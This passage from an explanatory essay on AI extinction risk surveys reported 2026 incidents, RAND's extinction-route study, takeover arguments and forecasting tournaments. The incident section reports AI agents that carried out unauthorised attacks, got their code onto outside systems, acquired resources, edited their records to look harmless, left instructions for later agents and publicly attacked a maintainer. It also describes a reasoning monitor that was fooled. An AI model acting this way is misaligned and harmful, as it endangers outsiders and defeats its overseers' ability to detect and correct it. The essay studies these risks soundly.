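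In a simulated exercise based on these incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. But in September 2026, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

A sceptic can fairly reply that all these systems were still trying to finish a task people had set. In its four cases, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight. It also searched 481 million records of its models' work, 9.2 million of which showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. The four cases involved only seven runs. Many of the records had nothing to do with hacking, so the behaviour seems to depend heavily on the situation.

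AISI's case is less reassuring about oversight. When someone publicly challenged the agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Misconduct happens outside tests too, and Anthropic describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer after he rejected its code.

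All this is strong evidence that current systems will sometimes harm outsiders to complete a task. There is much less evidence that any of them has a lasting aim of its own that it would pursue against humanity, but the extinction argument may not require such an aim. In Bostrom's example of the calculating machine, the system only does its assigned task, so recklessness and enough power would be sufficient.

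A lack of evidence for hidden aims is also hard to interpret, because a system capable of a treacherous turn would presumably pass tests for them. AISI noted in November 2025 that finding out whether a model will misbehave is much harder than finding out what it can do.

### The means to act

A system that is brilliant at mathematics but can only answer questions has little influence. Sienicki and Sienicki list four properties besides ability that help turn ability into action: autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence. Even a system with a narrow ability can become dangerous if it operates something important.

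The 2026 incidents include very small examples of AI systems acquiring resources. In Anthropic's most worrying case, the model looked for money to pay for a service it needed, found a free alternative, and eventually got its code onto 15 outside systems. Nobody had told it to look for money. This fits the prediction that resources become useful as a means to some other task.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, Axios adds, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The report predates that summer's incidents, which involved crude versions of several of these abilities. But controlling the world's power stations and factories would be vastly harder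 than breaking into a company's database.

The best sceptical argument is that AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply and maintain, and that a rogue system would need capable robots or human help to build anything physical. People might help without knowing the purpose, for instance because the system paid them, but they might also become suspicious. In AISI's test, the maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it.

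An AI system could keep trying, though. Suppose only one person in a hundred would fall for a particular trick. After 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Each attempt also gives someone a chance to raise the alarm, so the calculation favours the AI only if people ignore most of the failures or don't connect them.

### Stopping a rogue system

*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024) warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI. Nothing in 2026 came close to that. AISI's staff ended every run within about an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun up to three days earlier, and the alert came from general network security because AISI had no dedicated monitoring of the test. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

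Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks people have lumped together incidents with different causes. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he sees one common failure, that nobody was monitoring the systems. If he is right, much of the danger comes from poor security practice, which organisations already know how to improve.

Anthropic's tests mostly support him. Its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. The cyber filters on one of its commercial models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But one type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, failed on the worst incident. The reasoning was so convincing that the monitor, like the model, treated the target as simulated. More capable systems might produce explanations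 that are even harder to see through.

Sienicki and Sienicki express the general problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the ability of AI systems to cause important effects at time t, and C_control is the ability of people and institutions to understand, limit and interrupt them. The two have no common unit, so the formula cannot produce a number. It does show that better AI is not dangerous by itself if control improves as fast. But a constant gap may already be unsafe, and a growing gap may be harmless if the safeguards started with a wide margin.

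An off switch might not stop a rogue AI. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss systems that run in many places, people's dependence on them, and the difficulty of detecting a problem in time. Switching off software that hospitals, banks and power companies use would itself cause serious harm. Officials might therefore hesitate until they were certain there was a problem, which a capable rogue system would have good reason to hide.

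### RAND's test of the last step

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American that he, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They did not ask whether an AI would want to kill people. They counted only the death of the whole species, not a collapse of civilisation.

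The team examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering, which here means deliberately overheating the planet. The table gives the team's findings, including those that The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes from the report.

| Route | Main obstacle | RAND's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Too few warheads to reach or starve everyone | No plausible way to cause extinction |
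| Pathogens | Isolated communities would survive the first wave | Extinction not ruled out |
| Geoengineering | Hiding industrial production on a huge scale | A true extinction threat, but unclear how AI would help |

RAND considered three ways AI could start a nuclear war. A government could put AI into its chain of command, an AI could deceive decision-makers, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads, RAND expected some people to survive. The explosions could not hit everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland. RAND's conclusion agrees with the nuclear winter studies.

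RAND thought that a pathogen could probably be extremely lethal and spread rapidly around the world, but that some communities would isolate themselves. The AI would then have to find and kill these survivors while the power stations and data centres it relied on were failing for lack of staff.

Geoengineering came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. RAND calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, would leave nowhere on Earth cool enough for people. This would not require a runaway greenhouse effect, because every region could become lethally hot while the oceans remained. But factories on that scale are hard to hide, and gradual releases would give people time to react as the planet warmed. A rogue AI would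 have to keep both the gases and their purpose secret.

RAND concluded that an AI would need all of the following to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over important physical systems
- the ability to survive without people to maintain it
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection

The team also considered attacks that combine several routes. A pathogen would not have to kill quite so many people if nuclear weapons then destroyed the surviving population centres. A rough calculation shows how hard this would still be. If a disease killed 99% of humanity, about 80 million people would remain, and each of 12,000 warheads would have to kill some 6,700 of them:

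80 million ÷ 12,000 ≈ 6,700

The survivors would be scattered, and many would live in groups much smaller than that. RAND adds that a small population might later die out in a natural disaster that a larger one would survive.

RAND concludes that extinction by these three routes is not plausible unless an actor intends it, and that such an actor would still have to overcome major constraints. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident. He opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits. He wants fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety.

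The RAND study is good evidence that killing everyone is harder than many people assume, but weaker evidence that AI could not do it. Its hypothesis stands unless someone can describe a conclusive scenario, which is hard to do for technology that does not yet exist. The three routes it examines are also already known. A system better than people at science might find others, although nobody can estimate how likely that is.

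### An AI that already had control

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of extinction risks, replied that RAND had tested the wrong order of events. The Observatory argued that an AI could take control without killing everyone, just by making resistance seem pointless. It could then cause extinction by any method, over billions of years if necessary.

The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. It killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, then surrendered:

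1,150 ÷ 9 million ≈ 0.01%

The comparison fits loss of control better than extinction. The Dutch surrendered partly because they expected most of the population to live, and they might have fought on if they had expected everyone to die. The occupation ended after five years because outside armies defeated Germany, but nobody outside could rescue a world that an AI had taken over. This difference makes the Observatory's point stronger.

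With unlimited time, an AI could overcome most of the obstacles RAND describes. If it were securely in control, it could build robots to maintain its data centres before it harmed anyone, and it would no longer need to hide its factories. It could also take its time searching for isolated communities. But this reply assumes that the AI has already gained control and kept it, which is the hardest part of the argument to establish. RAND's findings still count against a sudden attack by an AI that depends on people.

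Researchers also disagree about whether an AI would have to intend human extinction to cause it. RAND's finding that extinction could not happen by accident applies only to the three routes it examined. People have driven other species to extinction without aiming to, often by taking over their habitat. An AI that controlled the world's industry might similarly change the air, water or temperature for its own purposes until nobody could survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives a similar example of a system that alters the environment without regard for human survival.

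Sceptics can reasonably argue that humanity might survive even a permanent loss of control. People might remain useful to the system, or keeping them alive might take few resources. If the system gave human survival even a little weight, it could leave some land habitable with little effect on its other aims, and a few thousand survivors would be enough to avoid extinction. Nobody has evidence about what such a system would do, so the step from lost control to extinction depends almost entirely on assumptions about its goals.

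Sienicki and Sienicki's October 2026 analysis separates the possibilities that RAND and the Observatory have in mind. In simplified form:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(AI disaster) × P(it proves permanent) + P(permanent loss without such a disaster)

The last part covers a gradual loss of control. Institutions might hand over one decision after another, each for a sensible reason, until people could no longer take the decisions back. With invented figures of 2% for a disaster, 5% for its permanence and 1% for a gradual loss, the total is:

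(2% × 5%) + 1% = 1.1%

RAND's evidence about survivors would lower only the 0.1% that comes from disasters. The other 1% might involve no deaths. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimate of their own and stress that dependence on AI is not the same as permanent disempowerment. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the arrangement.

### How AI could change the other hazards

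After its release, a rogue AI could run copies of itself elsewhere and, unlike an asteroid or a virus, study each countermeasure and change its plans. A defence that worked once might therefore fail the next time, so past attacks would be a less useful guide to future ones than past eruptions are for supervolcanoes.

AI could also make other hazards more or less dangerous without going rogue. Rendall and colleagues describe both possibilities for nuclear war. AI could lower the risk by helping inspectors monitor arms control agreements, and it might be less prone than frightened leaders to misjudge a crisis. Faster economic growth could also leave states with less to fight over.

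On the other hand, faster weapons leave governments less time to make decisions, which tempts them to automate those decisions. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions. Automated advice could also miss things that people notice. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne's view that software built to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that officials avoided.

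AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each overestimate their own strength. One might fear that its rival's AI could soon find its submarines and mobile launchers, and strike before that happened. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligent AI could overcome every countermeasure a nuclear state might use. Even if he is right, a government that mistakenly feared losing its ability to retaliate could still start a war.

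The effect on new technologies could be larger. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade. Self-copying nanomachines, if physics allows them, and mirror bacteria might then arrive much sooner, leaving governments fewer years to prepare. The same progress could also produce vaccines and detectors faster. Whether the added danger or the added protection would be greater depends on whether the defences arrive before the weapons.

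AI has little effect on the chance of a supereruption, although better forecasts and new ways of growing food could help people survive one.

Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race between the United States and China would encourage both countries to automate military decisions and cut safety testing, which would raise the risks of nuclear war and rogue AI. They do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, so they want the United States to cooperate on safety and avoid provoking a race.

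## Can the probability estimates be trusted?

The five-step argument about rogue AI gives a probability of anywhere from about 1 in 3 to 1 in 100,000, depending on how likely one thinks each step is. Most other estimates of extinction risk also rely partly on guesswork. Researchers have therefore asked what informed people believe after hearing opposing arguments, and whether their track records give reason to trust them.

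### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk generally. Participants first made forecasts individually, then debated in teams, wrote down the best arguments for high and low estimates, and revised their forecasts.

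Accuracy was hard to reward because anyone who correctly predicted extinction would not be alive to collect a prize. The organisers offered money for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the superforecasters and experts would answer. Someone who put a risk at 5% but expected superforecasters to say 0.5% would give both numbers, but only the 0.5% would affect their score. The hope is that good judges can also predict what other careful people will conclude. Hadshar reports some evidence for this on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether the same is true of forecasts for 2100.

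The table gives the median answers for 2100. A catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means a population below 5,000. Each row uses answers from experts on that hazard, except the last, which uses answers from experts across the whole tournament.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
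|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. People can therefore cite the same forecasters to rank either one as the greater threat.

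Dividing each extinction figure by the matching catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to kill everyone. For superforecasters, this is about 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear weapons and 1% for engineered pathogens. For the experts, it is 25%, 7% and 33%. These are ratios of medians, so small differences between them mean little, but superforecasters clearly thought an AI catastrophe was by far the most likely of the three to kill everyone.

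The two groups' estimates differed by only a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe but by a factor of seven for nuclear extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* suggests that they disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Some participants expected a catastrophic winter even after a war between India and Pakistan, while others doubted that a global war would cause one.

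Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from natural hazards other than disease at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. This is one of the few figures here that can be checked against a long record, and it is comfortably below the upper limits implied by humanity's survival so far. Their figure for nuclear weapons is close to Ord's 0.1%, even though his covers a broader set of outcomes. The large disagreements are about new technology, where his estimate is 26 times theirs for AI and more than 300 times theirs for engineered pathogens.

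### How solid are the expert figures?

The figures for engineered pathogens are the least reliable in the table. The organisers' funders worried that discussing how a virus could kill everyone might give someone ideas for an attack, so participants answered these questions only in separate surveys, without discussion. Fourteen biology experts completed the survey before the tournament, and seven completed the one afterwards, which produced the 1% estimate. That estimate is higher than the nuclear experts' 0.55%, but the tournament's experts as a whole ranked biological risks below nuclear ones.

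The biology experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero. Superforecasters expected about 0.19 such attacks, yet put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen a hundred times lower than the experts did. The experts may have had other routes to extinction in mind, such as an AI that releases a pathogen by itself, or a danger that arises only after 2050. They may also have estimated the extinction risk without checking it against their forecast of attacks.

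The nuclear sample had 13 experts and the AI sample about 30. Experts were hard to recruit, and 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quote figures showing that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' medians therefore reflect the views of people who study these hazards and were willing to spend months debating them. A random sample of virologists or nuclear engineers might answer differently.

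People who quote the tournament's results can easily lose the distinction between AI experts and superforecasters. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tournament's forecasters estimated roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century, but that was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that.

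### Four months without agreement

Neither group changed the other's views much, even though money was offered for persuasion. Two people who reason well and share all their evidence should usually move closer to agreement. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when nobody will find out for decades who was right.

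The format may also be to blame. *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, as saying that 59 questions were too many for participants to put enough effort into persuading each other on each one. He met no one in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning, and many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype. Another participant, commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recalled that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive. By then they had forgotten the details and had to rely on their notes.

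On nuclear weapons, people could not even agree on where to start. The most common base rate for a nuclear catastrophe was zero, since the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer than 10% of humanity. Some forecasters then used the "rule of three", a statistical shortcut for events that have never happened. If an event with a yearly probability p has not occurred in n years, the highest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of that record is roughly:

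3 ÷ n = 3 ÷ 77 ≈ 3.9% a year

Other forecasters counted any hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gives one or two events in 77 years, or 1.3% to 2.6% a year. Such an event is much smaller than a catastrophe, so they then had to guess how often one would lead to the other. Others excluded the Second World War as exceptional, which again left zero events. One team wrote that such choices could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

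Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Among the top fifth of each group, the median for extinction by AI was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. This is a good reason to favour the low figures only if reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' answers, reliably identifies good judges. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts, and superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community and have discussed forecasts together for years, so their scores may partly measure how well they know each other. The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people. Karger and colleagues did find that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how many others shared their concern, but that doesn't necessarily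 mean they were wrong about AI.

### Checking the early forecasts

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasts were known (many of the 59 questions covered several dates). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these outcomes with participants' forecasts. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved.

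| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasting record does not clearly favour the experts' 3% for extinction over the superforecasters' 0.38%, because the experts were less wrong about AI but more wrong about green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when experts had expected 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million.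 The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which explains both results.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but the typical participant did no better than a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, so the medians in the first table are probably a better guide than any one participant's opinion.

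Participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on extinction. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. A few dozen questions were unlikely to show whose extinction estimates were better, since Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it could take 100 million to expose a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. But the results do remove one popular argument for the low figures, that superforecasters should be trusted in any disagreement because of their record, since their record in this tournament was no better than the experts'.

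Forecasters who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the danger. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as deeply. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who now considers such AI certain therefore has reason to raise their estimate about fourfold, but even the raised median is only half the experts' original figure. When the organisers went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most did not want to change their answers.

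The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The June 2026 panel

In a newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as in the tournament, under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

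| Median expert answer | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk by 2100 | about 30% | 67% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%, which leaves about 5% for everything except AI. With slow progress, the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, so the total is roughly 6.7%, which again leaves about 5% for everything else. These are medians and do not combine exactly, but AI's share seems to grow because the panel expects more danger from AI, not because it expects AI to reduce the danger from war and disease.

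Events since 2022 look much more like the rapid scenario, at least for mental work. The mathematics result came years before most forecasters expected it, and AI agents have also quickly become better at hacking and engineering. Physical work is further behind, and even the Shanghai laboratory run by AI agents still needed people. But a system that works through long tasks by itself is more than "merely a capable assistant", so the 10% is the more relevant of the panel's two answers.

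The panel's 10% is the chance of an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so it isn't directly comparable to Ord's 10%. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than 7 billion people alive, and most such disasters might not threaten the species. If the 2022 AI experts were right that about a quarter of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, the panel's figure would imply an extinction risk of about 2.5%. Using the superforecasters' estimate of 18% instead of a quarter, the risk would be 1.8%.

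The AI experts surveyed in 2022 gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, without assuming any particular pace of AI progress. The 2026 panel gave a lower chance even when assuming rapid progress. The two studies recruited different people, and the earlier one sought out people who work on existential risk, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

Forecasters on the 2026 panel also disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others treated war and disease as separate dangers. A forecaster in the first group could attribute a larger share of the total risk to AI without believing that the total is any higher.

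### How the question changes the answer

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The June 2026 panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 1%, even with rapid progress.

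Much of the gap comes from how "catastrophic" is defined. In Saeri's survey, it could mean more than a million deaths, a threshold about 800 times lower than the panel's, or more than $100 billion in financial losses with no deaths. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the June 2026 panel gave a one in four chance that these losses would reach at least $93 billion a year by 2031 if progress is rapid. Ordinary fraud in one country could therefore come close to meeting the survey's definition of a catastrophe.

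Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different kinds of harm when they answered. They also report averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. The 24 categories overlap, so adding their probabilities together would count some harms more than once. The survey is useful for deciding which AI problems deserve attention soon, but it provides almost no information about extinction.

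Small changes in a question's wording can change the estimates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some were asked for the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way that advances in AI could cause this outcome, so the second figure should have been no higher than the first. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to picture.

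A much larger effect appeared when researchers asked members of the public about extinction in two formats. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. People who answered in odds, as in "1 in 1,000", gave a median of 1 in 15 million:

5% ÷ (1 in 15 million) = 750,000

The two versions also came with different examples of familiar probabilities, so the format may not be the only cause of the difference. At least one of these answers must be far off. Many people seem to start with a feeling such as "very unlikely" and then pick a number that suits the scale they are given. They associate percentages with elections and weather forecasts, and odds of one in several million with lotteries.

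A staff member at the Forecasting Research Institute thought the format would affect the tournament's participants less, because most experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker effect on the participants could matter. If switching to odds lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only 100, their 3% estimate for AI would become 0.03%, less than a tenth of the superforecasters' figure.

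### Who chooses to answer

Only 17% of the AI researchers invited to a 2022 survey replied. Suppose 200 researchers out of 1,000 are very worried about extinction and 40% of them answer, while only 10% of the other 800 do:

200 × 40% = 80 worried replies

800 × 10% = 80 unworried replies

Suppose a survey has a 16% response rate, close to the real survey's, and worried researchers send half of the replies even though they make up a fifth of the field. Nobody knows whether they were overrepresented this much in the real survey, but people who think the subject is silly do seem less likely to fill in a long questionnaire about it.

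Open forecasting sites have a similar problem. In the summer of 2022, the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 9%, while the forecast for a similar question on Metaculus was 30%. *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that the site may be especially popular with people who already worry about existential risk. By 2023, the Metaculus forecast had risen to 38%, and the site's forecast for an AI catastrophe had risen from 6% to 15%.

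Self-selection makes a high median among people who work on AI safety weak evidence by itself, just as a low median among people who have dismissed the subject would be. It does not show that the worried people are wrong. Someone might join the field because they examined the arguments and found them convincing, in which case their opinion is worth more than a stranger's.

### Why the two sides disagree about AI

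To find out what caused the disagreement, the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from its two extremes. Hadshar reports that the concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and could explain each other's arguments by the end. He therefore rules out simple misunderstanding as the cause of their disagreement. The two sides also agreed closely about the technology. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%.

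The researchers then looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides together. They expected the best single question to close only about one percentage point of the gap. One candidate was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If that happened, the sceptics' estimate would rise from about 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only a 1% chance, so the change they expected in their own view was tiny:

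1% × (1% − 0.1%) ≈ 0.009 percentage points

This makes the question a better test than it looks. The AI systems in the 2026 incidents showed crude versions of some of these abilities, but nothing close to the full list. But if an evaluator reaches that conclusion by 2030, the sceptics will have been badly surprised on a point they consider important.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. These outcomes included extinction, but also the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. A constant risk that reached 30% in 1,000 years would be:

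1 − 0.7^(1/10) ≈ 3.5% a century

This is about 30 times the sceptics' figure for the period to 2100. The broader definition may explain part of the difference, but the sceptics also seem to expect most of the danger to come later. Someone who holds that view has a reason to expect some of the danger sooner if AI advances much faster than they had predicted.

Karger also thinks the two sides disagree about how fragile the world is and how well institutions respond to trouble. The 2022 tournament supports this view, because participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease as well. If general pessimism or optimism shifts all of a person's answers together, it should distort the ranking of hazards less than it distorts each probability. The tournament's medians for AI and nuclear weapons fit this idea. The experts' figures for both were seven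 or eight times higher than the superforecasters', but each group put the risk of extinction by AI at about five times the risk from nuclear weapons.

The ranking is still not unanimous. Grilo's *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* finds that at the very low end of the tournament's forecasts, excluding zeros, the figure for nuclear extinction is about seven times the one for AI. Most participants nevertheless thought AI deserved more attention than it was getting. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the hazards, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear risk ahead of AI only in their final answers about how to spend $50 billion in a world that did not yet spend anything on preventing catastrophes.

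## Does extinction count for more than other disasters?

Superforecasters had reason to put nuclear risk ahead of AI when dividing the $50 billion, because they thought nuclear war was more likely to cause a global catastrophe by 2100. But they also thought AI was more likely to kill everyone. Which risk should take priority therefore depends on how much worse extinction is than a disaster with survivors.

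A lower threshold changes the order again. In 2024, Samotsvety's forecasters estimated how likely each of several hazards was to kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. The table lists their estimates alongside the superforecasters' medians from the 2022 tournament.

| Hazard | A million deaths in one year, next decade | A tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
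|---|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 4% (nuclear only) | 0.074% (nuclear only) |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 1% | 0.0018% |
| AI | 10% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 2.2% (weapons only) | 0.8% | 0.01% |

The columns come from different people and cover different periods, so only the order within each column means much. Natural pandemics fall from second place to third and then to last, while AI rises from third to first. Samotsvety's members gave answers for AI ranging from 1% to 40%. They also let one event count in several rows, so if an army used an AI-invented biological weapon in a world war, the event would count under AI, biological weapons and war.

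Sudden hazards meet a threshold with a time limit more easily than slow ones do. Samotsvety gave climate change only a 2.5% chance of killing a million people in one year. One member cited a World Health Organization projection of 250,000 extra deaths a year by 2050. At that rate, climate change would kill 2.5 million people in a decade without coming near a million in any single year.

The ranking also depends on the period considered. The superforecasters in Hadshar's summary put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0.001% from nuclear war and 0.0001% from AI. For extinction by 2050, they gave AI the higher chance, 0.03% compared with 0.01% for nuclear war. But they made these forecasts before AI's recent advances.

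The tournament's experts put AI first for both catastrophe and extinction, so the reversal appears only among superforecasters. For them, we can work out how much worse extinction would have to be for AI to come first. Suppose it is W times as bad as a smaller catastrophe. Subtracting each extinction figure from the matching catastrophe figure gives the chance of a catastrophe with survivors, and the two hazards tie when:

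3.926% + (0.074% × W) = 1.75% + (0.38% × W), which gives W ≈ 7

If only deaths count, which threat ranks first depends on how many people a smaller catastrophe typically kills. AI ranks first if the typical toll is 10% of humanity, which makes extinction ten times as bad, but nuclear war ranks first if the toll is a quarter, which makes extinction only four times as bad.

### Parfit's three outcomes

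The philosopher Derek Parfit thought extinction was far worse than a count of deaths suggests. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, though he expected most people to disagree.

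With today's population, the deaths at each step would be:

- from peace to 99%: about 8.1 billion
- from 99% to 100%: about 82 million

But the 82 million people who survived the smaller war could have descendants. The Earth should stay habitable for something like a billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so nearly all of human history may still be to come. Bostrom later put a number on this by assuming that a billion people live at any one time, each for about a century:

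1 billion people × 1 billion years ÷ 100 years = 10¹⁶ lives

That is more than a million times the number of people alive today.

Parfit argued that this loss matters because of the happiness those people would have had and because of what they might have achieved in science, the arts and morality. Someone who doubts that adding happy people makes the world better may still accept the second reason.

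The argument assumes that the survivors would probably recover. If they had only a 50% chance, the war that killed 99% would already have cost half of the expected future, and killing the rest would cost the other half. The two steps would then be about equally bad. On Metaculus, forecasters gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow a fall in population below 400 million. If the same figure applied here, and everyone who avoided extinction also recovered, the last step would be about 3.5 times as bad as the first:

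78% ÷ 22% ≈ 3.5

The argument also assumes that future lives would be good on the whole. If they contained more misery than happiness, their absence would not be a loss in Parfit's first sense.

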